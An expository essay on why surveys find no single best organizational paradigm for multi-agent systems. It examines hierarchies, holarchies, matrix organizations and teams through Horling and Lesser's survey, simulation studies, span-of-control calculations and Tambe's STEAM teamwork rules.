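# Why no single organizational model fits all multi-agent systems

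## What an organization of agents is, and what the surveys claim

A multi-agent system is a set of software agents that work on tasks together or side by side, and its organization is the pattern of roles, authority and communication among them. The field grew out of distributed artificial intelligence, and the textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Weiss, 1999) dates the field's beginnings to about twenty years earlier. Early agents were hand-written programs that interpreted speech, tracked vehicles or scheduled work. Today most agents are language models with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A designer who wants several of them to cooperate still has to settle who decides and who talks to whom.

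Researchers have borrowed ways of organizing agents from companies, governments, auctions and clubs. Surveys of their work list about ten general types and agree that none is best everywhere, but they don't explain why there are so many. Domains may differ so much that each needs its own form. Or researchers may never have settled certain design questions, and kept producing new models because nothing ruled the old ones out.

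### Agents, organizations and paradigms

*A Comprehensive Survey on Context-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as a computational entity that works on its own in an environment towards a goal. The agent perceives its surroundings, makes decisions from the information it has, and acts. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment, and what one does affects the others.

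Suppose someone asks whether a city's new bus lanes have shortened journeys to work, and five agents are available to find out. One searches academic papers, one reads official transport statistics, one searches local news, one runs calculations, and one writes. A designer can arrange them as a hierarchy, a tree in which instructions pass down and results pass up. The writing agent acts as an orchestrator, dividing the question among the other four agents, which don't message each other, and combining their results.

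The designer can also arrange the same five agents as a team, a group of cooperative agents committed to a common goal, in which any agent may message any other. Suppose the statistics agent discovers that the city changed how it measured journey times halfway through the period. In the team, it tells the calculating agent at once, and the news agent can start looking for the reason. In the hierarchy, the discovery reaches the calculating agent only if the orchestrator sees that it matters and passes it on. The team generates more traffic, however. With n agents, the hierarchy needs n − 1 links and the fully connected team needs n(n − 1)/2. For five agents that is 4 links against 10, and for twenty it is 19 against 190.

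The two cases have the same agents, tools and question, but different organizations. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define an organization as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behavior. By this definition, every multi-agent system has an organization, even if nobody wrote it down. The survey includes a real counterpart of the bus-lane example, a 1995 system called MACRON that gathered information to answer users' queries. Each of its gathering agents reported to two managers, a permanent one for its type of source and a temporary one for the current query.

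An organization leaves some decisions to its agents. Corkill, Garant and Lesser (2015), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Agent Organizations*, distinguish it from operational decisions, the choices that agents make from moment to moment, and compare organizational directives to job descriptions. For example, "the statistics agent handles official figures" is a directive, while the choice of which spreadsheet to open first is operational. The border between the two is not sharp. Horling and Lesser consider how long a pattern of interaction must last to count as an organization, and they choose the broadest answer, which includes even a pattern that exists for a single task.

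An organizational paradigm is a general type of organization, such as the hierarchy, that many actual systems share. Two hierarchies may differ in height, in the number of agents under each manager, and in how much the managers decide. A claim about a paradigm covers a whole class of systems, so it is harder to test than a claim about one of them.

### The survey by Horling and Lesser

Bryan Horling and Victor Lesser, of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, published their survey in the *Knowledge Engineering Review*. They describe nine paradigms and then a tenth category for mixtures:

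- Hierarchy: a tree in which instructions pass down and results pass up.
- Holarchy: a nested structure whose units act as wholes towards their members and as parts of a larger unit, with some autonomy at each level.
- Coalition: a short-lived group that forms because its members gain by acting together.
- Team: cooperative agents that try to maximize a joint result.
- Congregation: a long-lived group of agents with similar or complementary abilities, which makes suitable partners easier to find.
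- Society: an open system that agents may enter and leave, subject to shared norms.
- Federation: a group that deals with the outside through one delegated intermediary.
- Market: an arrangement in which bids and prices decide who does what or gets what.
- Matrix organization: a grid of authority in which one agent may answer to several managers.
- Compound organization: two or more of these at once over the same agents, side by side or nested.

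Their method is qualitative. For each paradigm they describe the typical structure, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, and explain how agents or designers set it up, with published systems as examples. A closing table lists each paradigm's key characteristic and some of its benefits and drawbacks. For the hierarchy, for example, it lists decomposition as the key characteristic, good handling of scale as a benefit and possible brittleness as a drawback.

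The survey has no task that all ten forms attempted, no shared score and no matched budget. Most of the measurements Horling and Lesser report come from within a single paradigm, such as an experiment on how tall a hierarchy of sensor-reading agents should be. For a direct comparison of hierarchies with markets, they refer the reader to an earlier analysis by Thomas Malone and Stephen Smith. The examples also come from very different settings, since many of the holarchies ran factories, the teams flew simulated military missions or played soccer, and the coalitions bought goods in electronic marketplaces. When one paradigm looks flexible and another rigid, the reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the paradigm and how much from the task its inventors chose for it.

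Horling and Lesser conclude that no approach is necessarily better than all others in all situations, and that a designer should choose one based on the system's goals, available resources and environment. They report that hierarchies, teams, coalitions and markets have been the most popular among researchers, and suggest that these four offer the most flexibility and ease of implementation. Popularity is weak evidence of this, since researchers may also copy what others in their field have already built.

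The conclusion that no single form is best everywhere is modest. It requires only that each form, including the hierarchy, do worse than another on at least one task. It doesn't show which form is best for a given task, or by how much. The survey's introduction also attributes two stronger claims to other researchers, that some situations need several organizations at once and that no situation has a perfect organization, but neither follows from the modest claim.

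### The evidence behind "generally agreed"

Early in the survey, Horling and Lesser write that it is "generally agreed" that no single type of organization suits all situations, citing four works that offer quite different kinds of support.

In *Organization self-design of distributed production systems*, Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo (1992) simulated agents that were built from if-then rules and could split and merge as demand changed. In their simulations, this adapted the system effectively to changing conditions, which supports the view that an organization that can change has an advantage over a fixed one when the load varies. The paper does not compare a hierarchy with a market or a team.

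The second citation, a 1998 article by Daniel Corkill and Susan Lander in *Object Magazine*, offers argument. According to *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015), the article lists conditions under which a deliberate organization matters more, including many agents, long-running and repetitive activities, shared resources, specialized or less capable agents, and little slack. It also stresses that no one organization is right for every situation. The conditions are sensible and each could be tested by experiment, but as listed they are advice from experienced builders.

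*Reflections on the Nature of Multi-Agent Coordination and Its Implications* (Lesser, 1998) also argues for a position, which Lesser calls a personal view drawn from 25 years of building multi-agent systems. One of the first, a distributed version of the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II, had three agents working on overlapping fragments of speech. They distracted one another with unreliable partial results and repeated work that another had already done. From such cases Lesser concludes that there is "no one best approach to organizing and controlling computational activities" once one counts the computation that reasoning about control requires.

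Lesser argues that careful coordination uses computation and messages, so it is worthwhile in some situations and wastes resources in others. This concerns how much agents should coordinate more than which paradigm to adopt. Lesser also notes that evaluations of these components had covered isolated parts, a few example tasks and small groups of agents.

The last of the four, a chapter by Kathleen Carley and Les Gasser in the textbook that Weiss edited, reviews computational organization theory, the study of organizations through computer models. It introduces students to concepts such as task, technology and organizational design, and to methods for running and validating simulated experiments. The chapter builds on a much older body of work on human organizations, including contingency theory, which holds that the best structure depends on conditions such as task, size and environment.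 Carley's own research in those years did compare structures. *Design Versus Cognition* (Carley, Prietula and Lin, 1998) used several computer models, experimental data and archival data to examine how the effect of an organization's design depends on how its agents think.

The four citations are one set of simulations of adaptation within one kind of system, two arguments from experience, and one textbook review. They are also not independent. Gasser is an author of two of them, Lesser wrote a third and co-wrote the survey that cites it, and Lesser's 1998 acknowledgements name both Corkill and Lander as close collaborators. The experts' agreement shows what a fairly small group had come to believe, but on its own it does not establish whether the cause lies in the domains. They may well be right, since people who have built these systems for decades know things that no experiment has recorded.

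### Later surveys, and one later test

Abbas and colleagues adapt their table of paradigms from Horling and Lesser, almost unchanged. They repeat the conclusion in nearly the same words and add that no paradigm fits everything, "at least till now". They also distinguish two ways of engineering these systems. In agent-centered design, the engineer specifies individual agents and lets a structure emerge, as in an ant colony. In organization-centered design, the engineer first sets roles and rules, then fits the agents to them. Here too, they recommend no single approach and say the choice depends on the nature and complexity of the application.

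The 2024 survey by Du and colleagues covers context-aware systems, whose agents adapt to information about their situation. It also lists ten structures, which it credits to an earlier survey. Unlike Horling and Lesser's list, this one includes "flat" and omits combinations of structures. Horling and Lesser described coalitions and congregations as typically flat, but didn't treat "flat" as a separate paradigm. Du and colleagues compare the ten structures by information flow, relationships among agents and goals, and they also advise choosing a structure based on the circumstances.

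Both papers are literature reviews, and neither group tested the structures against each other. Three surveys over two decades are therefore much weaker evidence than three such tests would be.

The Massachusetts laboratory did run a controlled test, though of a narrower question. Corkill and colleagues simulated a city where fires kept breaking out, with four call-center agents that each directed six fire brigades. In one condition, each center had its own region. In the other, all four were responsible for the whole city and had to decide who would take which fire. The score depended on fire damage, weighted by the importance of the buildings.

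Regions helped most when about 2.2 new fires broke out per time step, close to the limit of what the brigades could handle. With few fires, even badly coordinated centers had time to put them all out, and with far too many, no arrangement could save the city. When each center had twelve brigades, the peak moved to about 2.7 fires and regions helped over a wider range. When centers competing for the same fire could resolve the conflict immediately, regions gave a clear advantage only between about 2 and 2.5 fires per time step. The advantage was larger when resolving a conflict took ten time steps.

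When the experimenters spread the same 24 brigades over twelve centers with overlapping regions, the advantage of having regions disappeared. The whole analysis used more than 5,000 simulation runs. In a second system, where agents learned how to distribute tasks over a network, the benefit also shrank outside a middle range of load.

In 2015, ten years after the survey had reported general agreement, Corkill and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic study of organizational impact over so broad a range of conditions. Their experiment compares one organization with none, so it cannot rank hierarchies against teams or markets. It does suggest that any two structures compared under a light load, or one too heavy for either to handle, will probably perform about equally, whatever their merits.

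### Two explanations and what would tell them apart

One explanation for why there are many models is that domains differ. Factory scheduling, soccer and literature search put different demands on a group of agents, and each paradigm responds to some of those demands. Another explanation is that basic design questions remain open, such as how much a manager should decide or when agents should share partial results, so each research group answers them in its own way and names the result. "No single model fits all" is true under both explanations, so citing it can't help us choose between them.

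The two lead to different expectations. Suppose two structures, A and B, have the same agents, tools and budget, and let d be A's average score minus B's in a domain. If the better structure really depends on the domain, d should be positive in some domains and negative in others, by more than the spread between repeated runs. Something measurable in advance should also predict the sign of d, such as how far the task splits into parts that agents can do independently. The prediction has to hold in domains that weren't used to find the rule, because with enough features to choose from, one can always explain a reversal afterwards.

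In the bus-lane example, the orchestrator should do better on a question with four separate parts, and the team should do better on a question where each agent's findings change what the others should look for. If the orchestrator did better on both, that would count against the domain explanation, and if it did better everywhere, that would count against the surveys' claims too.

If instead the design questions are unsettled, the same structure should appear under several names, and d should change sign within a single domain. Rewording the orchestrator's instructions, changing the rule for passing on partial results, or rerunning the same experiment would be enough to reorder the ranking. Language models often give a different answer when rerun, so a ranking based on one run per task cannot distinguish this case from a real difference between domains.

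The little evidence so far is mixed. In the fire simulation, a measurable feature, load relative to capacity, predicts when organization matters. But the advantage mostly fades as the load moves away from the peak, whereas the domain explanation requires it to reverse. The variation with twelve centers fits the other account better, because changing how finely the work was divided removed the whole effect while the city and the number of brigades stayed the same. An experimenter who started with twelve centers would have reported that regions of responsibility make no difference. The change of "flat" from a property to a paradigm is a small instance of the pattern expected in names, and Horling and Lesser grant that the boundaries between some of their paradigms are not sharp.

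Both explanations can be partly true, in which case the useful question is how much each contributes. Answering it means comparing how much d varies between domains with how much it varies when only the implementation changes. That requires experiments that vary both, and some idea of why a tree of managers should do well on one task and badly on another.

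## Hierarchies, holarchies and matrix organizations

Hierarchies were perhaps the first form of organization that researchers deliberately gave to groups of agents. They suit tasks that can be divided into subtasks, because the designer can arrange the agents in the same tree structure as the subtasks.

### How a hierarchy works

Suppose a transport ministry asks the bus-lane question about 64 cities instead of one. A single orchestrator would struggle to read everything 64 city agents find, so the designer adds a layer of regional managers. Each city agent reports to one of these managers, and the managers report to the orchestrator.

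The top agent divides the goal into one subgoal per region. Each regional manager divides its subgoal again and sends each of its city agents an instruction, such as to find journey times before and after the bus lanes opened. City agents have no subordinates, so they do the searching and reading themselves. Each manager then combines the reports it receives into one shorter report and sends it to its own manager, until the top agent can answer the ministry.

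In a strict hierarchy, agents exchange messages only with their own manager and their own subordinates. Horling and Lesser point out that each agent then deals with only a few others, however many the system contains, and receives less irrelevant data. But two city agents in different regions can't share findings directly, even if they are analyzing the same national statistics.

Hierarchies also differ in who makes the decisions. Mark Fox, one of the early researchers to apply management science to computer systems, argued in *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems* (1981) that a task's complexity and uncertainty, along with limited resources, are important in deciding how to distribute a system. Horling and Lesser summarize three forms of hierarchy that Fox described in 1979.

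In a simple hierarchy, the top agent makes all the decisions. The ministry's top agent would choose which documents each city agent reads.

A uniform hierarchy spreads authority across its levels. Agents decide matters for which they have both the information and the authority, and pass up only what they can't settle. For example, a city agent could choose between two conflicting figures for one bus route. Its regional manager would decide how to handle two cities that measure journeys differently, and the top agent would receive only problems that affect the whole comparison.

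A multi-divisional hierarchy splits the organization by product. If the ministry also wants a report on cycle paths, each report gets its own division, which has its own searchers, statisticians and writers and complete control over its work. An agent above the divisions evaluates them and offers guidance but stays out of their decisions. This minimizes outside interference, but two divisions may each keep a statistics agent that is idle half the time.

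Designers still build strict trees for today's AI agents. In Paperclip, a system for running companies staffed by AI agents, one agent is the chief executive and every other agent reports to exactly one manager. Managers assign work to their reports, and costs add up along the tree, so the company's owner can see what each branch spends. According to the documentation, without the tree nobody knows who is responsible for a failure, agents don't know whom to give work to, and several of them may work on the same problem. Much of this case rests on accountability and control of spending, which have little to do with how fast a tree gets an answer.

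### Where hierarchies fail

If the top agent fails, the branches lose contact with one another. Starting a replacement may be easy, but Horling and Lesser note that restoring the information its predecessor had gathered can take a lot of effort. Moore's *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) still lists the single point of failure as a weakness of centralized control.

A manager can also receive more than it can process. If all 64 city agents sent their raw documents to the top agent, most of the other agents would have to wait for it. Adding levels reduces the top agent's load, but each level adds delay because a manager has to read the reports, combine them and pass the result on.

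Managers can reduce the load by summarizing, but they may leave out a detail that matters. Suppose one city agent discovers a change in measurement method, as the statistics agent did earlier. The regional manager has sixteen cities to cover and reports only that journeys in the region became 6 percent shorter. The top agent then compares regions using a figure that is partly an artifact, and it has no reason to ask about measurement methods. Moore writes that leaders who hear too little from below lose touch with local conditions, while too much data from below overwhelms them. Horling and Lesser advise placing each decision where an agent can have as much useful information as it can handle and where summaries haven't made that information too vague.

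Designers commonly relax a strict hierarchy in two ways. They can add direct links between branches, so that fewer messages have to travel up and down the tree. They can also let an overloaded agent clone itself and hand some of its tasks to the copy, much as the agents simulated by Ishida and colleagues split when demand rose. Clones use additional resources, and their results may need an extra step to reach their destination, so such systems also merge or delete clones that are no longer worth keeping.

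### How many subordinates a manager should have

The number of subordinates per manager, which organization researchers call the span of control, determines the tree's height. A simple formula shows the tradeoff between overload and delay. Suppose N reports come from the bottom of the tree and every manager has k subordinates. A manager needs time c to absorb each report, or k·c for all of them, and sending its own report up adds a delay d. Managers on the same level work in parallel, so the whole level takes k·c + d.

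Each level reduces the number of reports by a factor of k, so it takes log_k(N) levels to get from N reports to one. The upward pass therefore takes

log_k(N) × (k·c + d).

With the ministry's 64 cities and c = 1, the times are as follows.

| Subordinates per manager (k) | Levels | Managers | Time with d = 0 | Time with d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 27 |
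| 8 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 26 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 69 |

When messages arrive instantly, spans of 2 and 4 tie for fastest at 12. A flat tree, in which one manager reads all 64 reports, takes more than five times as long. With a delay of d = 5 per level, the tree with a span of 2 is much slower because its reports pass through six levels, and a span of 8 becomes the fastest of the four. The span of 8 overtakes the span of 4 when d exceeds 4, and the flat tree overtakes the span of 8 only when d exceeds 48.

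If we treat k as a continuous number, the best span for any delay satisfies k(ln k − 1) = d/c. This gives a span of about 2.7 for d = 0 and about 6.1 for d = 5. In this model, the best span is the same for 64 cities as for 6,000, because a larger N multiplies the time of every shape by the same factor.

This is a small example of what the domain explanation needs. The ranking of two structures reverses, and the ratio d/c, which can be measured in advance, predicts when. But it is a calculation, not an experiment, and both structures are hierarchies. The formula also leaves out the instructions sent down the hierarchy, the extra resources that 63 managers use compared with 9, and the details that each extra summary may lose.

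So and Durfee (1996), in *Designing Tree-Structured Organizations for Computational Agents*, analyzed a fuller version. Their model task is adding N numbers. The top agent splits the list among k subordinates, which split their parts again, until each agent at the bottom has a few numbers to add. The partial sums then travel back up. One addition takes time τ and one message takes time δ. A manager can send only one assignment at a time, so its subordinates start and finish at intervals of δ.

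The time that each level adds depends on whether messages or additions are slower. If a message takes no longer than an addition, results arrive at least as fast as the manager can add them up, and the level takes 2δ + kτ, for one message down, one message up, and k additions. This is the formula above with c = τ and d = 2δ. If messages are slower than additions, the manager mostly waits for results, and the level takes (k + 1)δ + τ.

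Slower messages always favor wider spans in the simpler formula, but only up to a point in So and Durfee's model, because a manager with many subordinates has many messages to send, one after another. The best span is about 2.8 when messages take almost no time, rises to about 4.4 when a message takes as long as an addition, and falls back to about 3.6 when messages take nearly all the time. For large tasks, these values don't depend on N or on how many numbers each bottom agent adds.

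So and Durfee give the example of adding 32 numbers, two for each bottom agent. If messages and additions both take one unit of time, their formulas give 18 units for a span of 2, 14 for a span of 4, and 20 for a flat tree with 16 subordinates. A single agent adding all the numbers needs 32 units. The tree with a span of 4 is faster than the other two at every ratio of message time to addition time, but once a message takes more than 2.8 times as long as an addition, the single agent is faster than all three trees.

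The narrow range of good spans depends on the assumption that managers send assignments one at a time. So and Durfee concede that this may be unrealistic, since computer networks also let a sender continue before its message arrives. If a manager can send all its assignments at once, message time again adds a fixed delay per level, and slow messages can raise the best span well above 4.4.

So and Durfee also compared predicted and measured times for Distributed Big Brother, a working system that checked the status of computers on a network. A top manager oversaw a manager for each local network, which assigned groups of machines to group managers. The larger local network had 117 machines, and each took about 13 seconds to check. With one group manager, a full check took 34 minutes (predicted 26–35); with two, 18 minutes (14–19); with three, 14 minutes (10.7–14.7); and with four, 12 minutes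 (9.5–12.5). Every measurement fell within its predicted range, near the slow end.

That supports their way of calculating response times, but it doesn't test the best span, because the time was still falling at four group managers and they didn't try five. Most of the delay came from a rule that the local manager handed out one assignment a minute, and very little came from message speed. An older centralized program needed 26 minutes for the same 117 machines, 8 minutes less than a hierarchy with only one group manager.

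### Tall and short trees of sensors

When managers add numbers, a partial sum contains everything the next manager needs. In most tasks a summary loses information, so the height of the tree affects the quality of the answer as well as its speed. Yadgar, Kraus and Ortiz measured both effects in *Scaling-up Distributed Sensor Networks*, using a simulation in which 1,000 moving radar sensors tracked about 1,500 targets at a time in an area of 10 by 10 kilometers. Each sensor could detect targets up to 100 meters away, and together the sensors covered about 8 percent of the area. Over one simulated hour, 5,700 targets entered the area, each moving in a straight line at a steady speed.

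After four consecutive measurements, a single sensor can only narrow a target's position and velocity down to two possibilities, so it sends both to its leader. The leader collects reports from several sensors and looks for sightings that lie on one straight path, which usually rules out the wrong possibility. It then sends its own superior the confirmed paths, the likely paths, and any reports it couldn't fit to a path. The superior covers a larger area, so it may be able to match a leftover report from one leader with one from a neighboring leader.

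Yadgar and colleagues tested hierarchies with one to four levels of leaders. Each level had four times as many leaders as the one above, so the four systems had 1, 5, 21 and 85 leaders. A single leader took 16,000 seconds, or more than four hours, to process one hour of data, so it could never have kept up. The slowest agent needed 35 minutes with two levels and 10 minutes with four. Adding levels increased the total data sent but reduced the average amount each leader received.

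As levels were added, the share of targets that the system tracked accurately fell slightly, to 83 percent with four levels. The average time to work out a target's path rose from 100 seconds with one level to 106 with four. Yadgar and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to fragmentation. In the four-level system, the lowest leaders each covered one of 64 pieces of the area, so each had fewer sightings to match.

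The loss was probably small because of how leaders summarize in this task. Once a leader knows a target's path, it can replace many readings with one equation without losing anything, and it passes on the reports it can't explain. A regional manager who condenses sixteen cities into a paragraph has no such equation, but the system's designers could still require every summary to include the findings that the manager couldn't explain. In the ministry's system, the change in measurement method might then have reached the top agent.

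The best height for this hierarchy also depended on the computer's speed. Yadgar and colleagues ran the simulation on a Pentium 4. With the same targets and sensors, a leader that ran ten times faster would have processed the hour's data in about 27 minutes, and the single-leader system would have been both feasible and the most accurate.

The experiment also shows that a hierarchy tolerates some failures much better than others. When half the messages between sensors and their leaders got lost, the number of tracked targets fell by only 5 percent. The system could lose up to 13 percent of its lowest-level leaders and still work well, but at 18 percent or more it performed very poorly. The simulated agents didn't reorganize after a failure, so when a leader stopped working, everything its sensors saw was lost. By contrast, the managers in So and Durfee's network monitor watched one another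 for failures and reassigned roles to fill the gaps, which required complex algorithms for detecting a loss and choosing a successor.

### Holarchies

A hierarchy also depends less on its top if each unit runs more of its own affairs. Arthur Koestler coined the word *holon* in his 1967 book *The Ghost in the Machine* for something that is both a whole and part of something larger. The word combines the Greek *holos* (whole) with a suffix for a part. A liver, for example, is an organ made of cells and also part of a body. Designers of agent systems adopted the idea mainly for business and manufacturing, where a company contains factories, which contain workshops, which contain machines.

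A holon has partial autonomy. If it had none, the holarchy would be a strict hierarchy, and if it had complete autonomy, there would be no organization. Horling and Lesser don't specify how much autonomy a holon should have between these extremes, and the amount may differ even between similar holons on the same level. Typically, a holon takes on tasks from the larger unit it belongs to and decides how to do them.

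Suppose a car factory asks its paint shop for 40 blue doors by Thursday. The shop decides which robot paints which door and in what order. If a robot breaks down on Tuesday, the shop reschedules the work, and it doesn't need to tell anyone as long as the doors will still be ready by Thursday. In a simple hierarchy, the factory's controller would need to know how many robots there are and which one is broken, and the shop would have to wait for new instructions.

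Horling and Lesser point out that the same ignorance makes the system hard to predict. The factory's controller doesn't know how the paint shop works, so it can't easily tell whether the shop could also paint 30 doors red by Friday. The uncertainty adds up along a production line. If a car passes through five workshops and each promises only to finish in two to four days, the car will take between 10 and 20 days. Asking the workshops for details would narrow the range but also bring back the communication that autonomy was meant to reduce.

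A holon needs some way to deal with the outside as a single unit. *Structures generated in a multi-agent system performing information fusion* (Paggi, Lara and Soriano, 2025) describes the most widespread solution, the head-and-body holon, which it credits to Fischer and colleagues. One agent, the head, coordinates the other members and handles all communication with the outside, so outsiders see only one agent. The other members form the body and do everything else. This arrangement recreates the weakness of the hierarchy on a smaller scale, because a holon whose head fails can no longer receive orders or report results.

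Paggi and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, for any group of agents in a system, one can construct a single holon that replaces the group without changing the system's behavior. The holon's possible states are all the combinations of its members' states, and its perceptions and actions are combined in the same way. Any group can therefore count as a holon, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one grouping to another. The construction doesn't save any work by itself, since three agents with ten states each become one holon with 1,000 states. The saving comes from the information the holon's head withholds from outsiders.

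Paggi and colleagues focus more on when holons are worth forming. They argue that agents tend to form holons when they can all communicate with one another but have limited energy, time or message capacity. This fits how rapidly the number of links grows as a fully connected team gets larger.

Manufacturing systems need temporary holons for individual orders. In a design by Zhang and Norrie that Horling and Lesser describe, permanent holons represent the factory's products, its product models and its resources, such as machines and conveyors. A mediator holon connects them by managing orders, finding product data and coordinating resources. For each new task, the mediator creates a temporary mediator holon, which the system deletes when the task is finished. An order for 200 pump housings would have its own agent to follow it until delivery, while the machines that make the housings stay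 in their permanent groups.

### Matrix organizations

In the manufacturing example, a machine may serve several orders at once, each with its own mediator. A matrix organization makes such overlap official. Its name comes from a table with agents as rows and managers as columns, where check marks show which managers have authority over which agents.

Sharing an agent is useful when its skill is scarce. If the ministry's bus-lane and cycle-path projects each need a statistics agent for part of the day, one agent can serve both project managers. MACRON similarly drew only the agents each query needed from its permanent pools. Horling and Lesser note that fixed teams would have left some members idle on some queries, and that without pools the system would have had to search through all its agents for each query.

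In a matrix organization, an agent's managers can make conflicting demands. Horling and Lesser warn that the agent may become dysfunctional if its managers pull it in too many directions. It therefore needs either a way to rank its commitments and enough autonomy to settle small conflicts, or a way to refer conflicts to someone who can resolve them.

*Using and Maintaining Organization in a Large-Scale Sensor Network* (Horling, Mailler and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that used all of these. Its radar sensors stayed in fixed positions, and the area was split into rectangular sectors. In each sector one agent, the sector manager, scheduled scans for new targets. When a scan found a target, the sector manager chose an agent to be the target's track manager. The track manager asked the sector managers which sensors could see where the target was heading. Because no sensor could locate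 a target alone, it then requested measurements from several sensors at about the same time.

When two targets pass close to the same sensor, it may receive requests from both track managers while the sector manager still expects it to scan for new arrivals. Tracking has a fixed priority over scanning, which settles part of the conflict. The sensor then chooses locally between the two track managers. It can alternate between them or compare the importance each has assigned to its request, which may be high, for example, because few other sensors can see the target. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the track managers negotiate directly, and one of them may accept fewer measurements or switch to other sensors.

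A sensor that always puts tracking first may miss a new target. If it alternates, both track managers may get too few simultaneous measurements to locate anything. Negotiation could avoid both problems, but it needs messages, and the sensors shared eight radio channels, each about as fast as a 14.4-kilobit modem. Wagner and Lesser proposed a more general method, in which an agent values each task for itself and for each manager it would serve, then weighs these values against one another. Someone must still decide how much each manager should count.

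Horling and colleagues simulated 36 sensors and 4 moving targets to test how large the sectors should be. They divided the area into 1 to 36 sectors and ran each arrangement ten times. With many small sectors, track managers had to consult more sector managers as targets moved. Total message traffic rose, the sensors took fewer measurements, and the estimated positions became less accurate. With a few large sectors, total traffic was lower, but a handful of agents handled far more of it than the rest, and messages about tracking traveled farther.

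They concluded that a sector should have between 4 and 9 sensors, close to the 6 to 10 they had expected, and described their numbers as quite specific to this domain. As with the span of control, an intermediate size works best because increasing the size reduces one drawback and worsens another. The experiment varied sector size but always used shared sensors, so we can't tell from it whether sensors with only one manager each would have done worse.

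The matrix suits sensors well because each has its own position and orientation and so can't be copied. AI agents are usually easy to copy. Under Paperclip's rule of one manager per agent, two departments that both need a statistician can each have their own, and neither copy will receive conflicting orders. However, the departments pay for two agents instead of one, and what one copy learns isn't automatically available to the other. The case for several managers is stronger when agents depend on something only one of them can use at a time, such as a laboratory instrument or the only connection to a live database.

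## Teams, coalitions and congregations

A hierarchy works because some agents can give others orders. Members of a team cooperate because they are committed to a common goal, members of a coalition because they gain from acting together, and members of a congregation because it is convenient to have suitable partners nearby.

### Joint intentions

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque explained teamwork by contrasting a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and lights but have no common goal, so one who learns that the bridge ahead is closed can simply turn around. A driver in a convoy shares a goal with the others and has to tell them.

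Their theory of joint intentions turns this duty into a definition. As Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), sets it out, a team is jointly committed to a goal p if three conditions hold:

- All members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
- They mutually believe that each of them will hold on to p until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

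Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The third condition covers a member who privately discovers that p is finished. That member may stop pursuing p but remains committed to making the discovery mutually believed, which usually requires sending a message.

Tambe turned to the theory after hand-written coordination had failed. His simulated helicopter pilots flew in companies of up to eight in military training exercises, and their programmers had written a specific plan for each time one pilot had to inform another. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander finished a battle and flew home without its company. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a detour to avoid it. The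 programmers could patch each failure after seeing it, but new ones appeared as the companies grew and the missions became more complex.

### How STEAM runs a team

Tambe replaced the special plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. Before a team pursues a goal, its leader broadcasts the goal to the members. They then broadcast their commitment one after another, and nobody starts until everyone has committed. If the commitments don't arrive within a time limit, the leader repeats its message. In the theory, one refusal prevents a joint commitment, but STEAM has no method for negotiating disagreements, so members go along with the leader's choice. In this respect, its teams contain a small hierarchy.

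Suppose the company is flying home and one pilot sees enemy tanks on the route. The flight plan can no longer be achieved, so the pilot must tell the company before it takes evasive action. The message also gives the tanks' position and direction, because the designer has declared that the next goal, evading them, depends on this information.

STEAM also needs to know when the loss of one member makes the whole goal impossible. The designer therefore states how the members' roles combine:

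- In an AND-combination, every role is necessary. A company waiting for its scouts needs both the scouts and the pilots who will attack afterwards.
- In an OR-combination, one successful role is enough. A company can continue an attack as long as one pilot still has ammunition.
- In a role dependency, one agent can perform its role only if another performs its own. Pilots flying in formation all depend on the lead helicopter.

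When these rules imply that the goal has become unachievable, the team adopts a new joint goal of repairing the failure. If one critical role is missing, members look for an agent or subteam that has the necessary abilities and whose present role is not also critical. A suitable candidate announces that it is taking over the role and then drops its old commitments. For example, when a company received orders that named no scouts, one of its subteams could volunteer. If only a scout survives the flight, no substitution can save the mission, but the scout now infers this and returns to base instead of waiting for the lost company.

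### The price in messages

If a team of n agents follows the protocol literally, it needs n broadcasts to adopt a goal and at least one more to end it. Eight pilots would send nine messages per goal even if nothing went wrong, and missions consist of many goals. STEAM therefore lets an agent stay silent when the others probably already know or when a misunderstanding would do little harm.

Let B be the benefit to the team of ending a goal together, C the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't know the goal has ended, and M the penalty if they act on outdated beliefs. Sending the message gives B − C, and silence gives B − τM on average. An agent should therefore communicate when

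τM > C.

In the team of five agents studying bus lanes, suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 1 and the statistics agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the others don't know what it has just learned. If it has learned that the city changed how it measured journey times, and the penalty for the team not knowing this would be 20, then τM is 18 and the agent should report it. If it has just finished reading one spreadsheet, and the penalty for the others not knowing would be 0.5, then τM is 0.45 and it should stay silent. STEAM itself uses only rough values (low, medium and high), and the designer has to supply the penalties.

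Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team. The balanced team used the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team communicated only when the penalty for a misunderstanding was high. They flew the same attack mission under six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. The balanced team completed the mission in all six. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them was higher, and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded every time, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed, and in the normal condition it got stuck on the way to the battle because it withheld a message that the others needed.

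In further runs with larger teams, with all agents sharing one workstation, the cautious version could not keep up with real time beyond six agents in the attack mission and seven in a transport mission. The reckless team completed the transport mission with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team. But when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team still behaved properly and the reckless team did not. Most of the balanced team's extra messages thus protected it against such disruptions, though they can seem unnecessary when everything goes to plan.

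All three versions were teams with the same goals and roles, but their traffic differed by a factor of ten or more. The result of a test comparing teams with hierarchies could therefore depend on which version the experimenter had built.

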